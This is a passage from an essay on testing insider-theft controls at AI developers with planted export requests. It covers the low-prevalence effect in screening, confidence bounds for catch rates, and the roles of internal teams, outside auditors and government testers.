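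Wilson said that investigators had found no evidence of cheating at other bases. When a reporter asked whether they had specifically asked officers there about cheating, Wilson replied that they had questioned focus groups and that he had asked every crew member to disclose potentially disqualifying information. This was weak reassurance, because people who have cheated have an obvious reason not to volunteer it.

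The Air Force also concluded that it had stopped keeping training separate from evaluation. It planned to put less weight on perfect classroom scores and more on how crews performed in the field. A developer that demands a 100% catch rate, or puts approvers' individual scores in their promotion files, would give them a similar reason to warn each other about planted requests. The developer could instead report scores by team and use individual results only to decide who needs practice.

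### Rare threats and planted ones

People searching for something rare miss it more often than something common. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a mock baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate four-fold. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets when 10% of images or fewer contain one. Real threats are much rarer, at well below 1% in airport baggage and cancer screening, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*.

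Trained staff have the same difficulty. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and American airport screeners. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, when targets are rare, people examine fewer objects, decide sooner that nothing is there, and become less willing to say they have found something. They raise fewer false alarms but also miss more of the targets.

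Airports try to counter this with threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes targets more common, gives screeners the frequent feedback that real threats almost never provide, and lets the airport measure how well screeners do.

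Some experimental evidence supports using planted threats. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of improving searches for rare targets. Only one helped, which was to insert short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback, and it also increased false alarms. Making people respond more slowly didn't help, and neither did having two people search together, which is discouraging for a developer that hopes to improve approvals by adding a minimum reading time or a second reader.

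*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* was less favourable, finding that planted targets did not improve sensitivity over double screening, so a developer may do as well by paying for a second reviewer. Rewards may also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards improved the detection of rare targets, although target frequency had a stronger effect. But bonuses carry a risk, since money was among the things at stake in the exercises at Y-12.

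Most of this research concerns people who look at pictures for a few seconds, so it may not apply to someone reading logs or approving exports. The idea is still easy to try. A log reader could start each shift by reviewing ten old flags, five of them planted thefts, and learn immediately which ones she got right. She would then review the real flags, where a theft might appear once a year. Her supervisor should watch whether she starts to report too many innocent colleagues.

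Planting many threats also raises the measured catch rate. If a reader finds nine of ten planted entries in one week, this shows how well she works when she expects to find something, but not how well she would work after six months without one. The developer therefore has to keep planting entries to keep the benefit, and it should vary them so that she doesn't just learn to recognize the test team's habits. The DOE Office of Inspector General (2013) says much the same about the security dogs at Y-12, whose performance depends on continual, realistic testing.

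### How many tests are enough

If staff catch a share p of a certain kind of theft, the chance that they catch n planted thefts in a row is pⁿ. At a true rate of only 55%, they would still catch five out of five about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). Catching all five therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is above about 55%.

To find this lower limit for any number of tests, set pⁿ equal to 0.05 and solve for p, which gives p = 0.05^(1/n):

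| Planted anomalies, all caught | True catch rate is above (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

If staff miss one of the 20, the limit falls from 86% to about 78%.

Failures can be informative after far fewer tests. A manager might claim that approvers catch 99% of bad requests. If that were true, the chance of at least one miss in five tests would be 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%, so a single miss is a good reason to doubt the claim.

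Bunn and Sagan describe a small test of this kind. A company that made radiation monitors gave a security expert a radioactive sample that it was sure its monitor would detect. He carried the sample through undetected three times out of five. This was enough to show that the company's confidence was misplaced, but five trials are too few to estimate the monitor's detection rate well. A monitor that detects 81% of samples would still miss at least three out of five about 5% of the time.

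Larger tests can settle whether a control works. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators got banned items past American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. With three catches in 70, the true catch rate was almost certainly below about 11%, at least for the methods those investigators used.

These calculations assume that the tests are independent and resemble real thefts. If all 20 planted requests named a destination outside the company, 20 catches would show only that staff recognize that sign. If a developer runs five tests at each of four sites and staff pass them all, it can claim only that the catch rate at each individual site is above 55%, not 86%.

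Short planted tests can measure a catch rate, because a developer could plant 59 export requests in a year, or slightly more than one a week. Insider exercises that last for weeks are better for finding weaknesses that nobody had thought of, but a developer could not run 59 of them. The exercises at Y-12 cost $50,000 to $85,000 each, so 59 would have cost roughly $3 million to $5 million.

### Who should run the tests

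An internal team can test more often than outsiders can, and it knows what a realistic request looks like. But it may report to the managers a bad result would embarrass, and its members socialize with the people they test. Outsiders are more independent but usually know less about the work, and a firm that depends on the developer for its next contract may be reluctant to report that the controls failed.

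*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025), compares how American nuclear, chemical, health and other industries enforce security rules. It finds that companies are less likely to comply fully when nobody independent checks. American health regulators at first relied mainly on organizations' own assessments of their patient data protections. When the regulators began auditing a sample, they found widespread failures, and many organizations lacked basic safeguards. The Department of Defense let its contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found that they did not consistently apply the required controls. The department now requires independent assessments of many contractors.

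An outside check can be superficial too. Mitch and colleagues cite a study of the payment card industry in which some approved scanning tools missed known weaknesses, so companies with serious unresolved problems received certificates. One security expert told them that detailed rules can lead companies to treat compliance as a "check-the-box" exercise. If an auditor asks only whether every approver has completed a course, a developer could pass even if its approvers catch almost nothing.

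Government testers may know how foreign intelligence services operate, and they don't depend on the developer for their income. The strictest AI regime that Mitch and colleagues outline would include government inspections, government attempts to break into developers' systems, and whistleblower protection. But governments can run short of staff. The number of investigators enforcing the health-data rules fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, and at one point only 60 people covered more than a million organizations. There are far fewer frontier AI developers, so a small, skilled team could visit each one often.

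Mitch and colleagues could not say which approach produces the best security, because little public data exists on how well the organizations under each regime perform. They also interviewed relatively few current employees of AI companies.

Existing rules require less than this. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, including from people inside the company, and how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. But the law doesn't require an outside security audit, so a developer could comply by describing a two-person rule that nobody has tested.

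Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, also from 2025, went further. Its security standard called for plans that Anthropic expected to include independent attacks by expert testers and audits of a sample of its controls to check whether they work in practice. The audits could include planted export requests, but the policy did not mention them.

A developer could have its own team run short tests every week, because the team knows the systems. An outside auditor would choose the kinds of test and the dates, hold the list of what the team had planted, and receive the results before management. The auditor should learn enough about the approvers' work to write some test requests without help from the approvers' manager. Government specialists could add occasional exercises based on methods foreign spies have used that neither the company nor a commercial auditor is likely to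 know.
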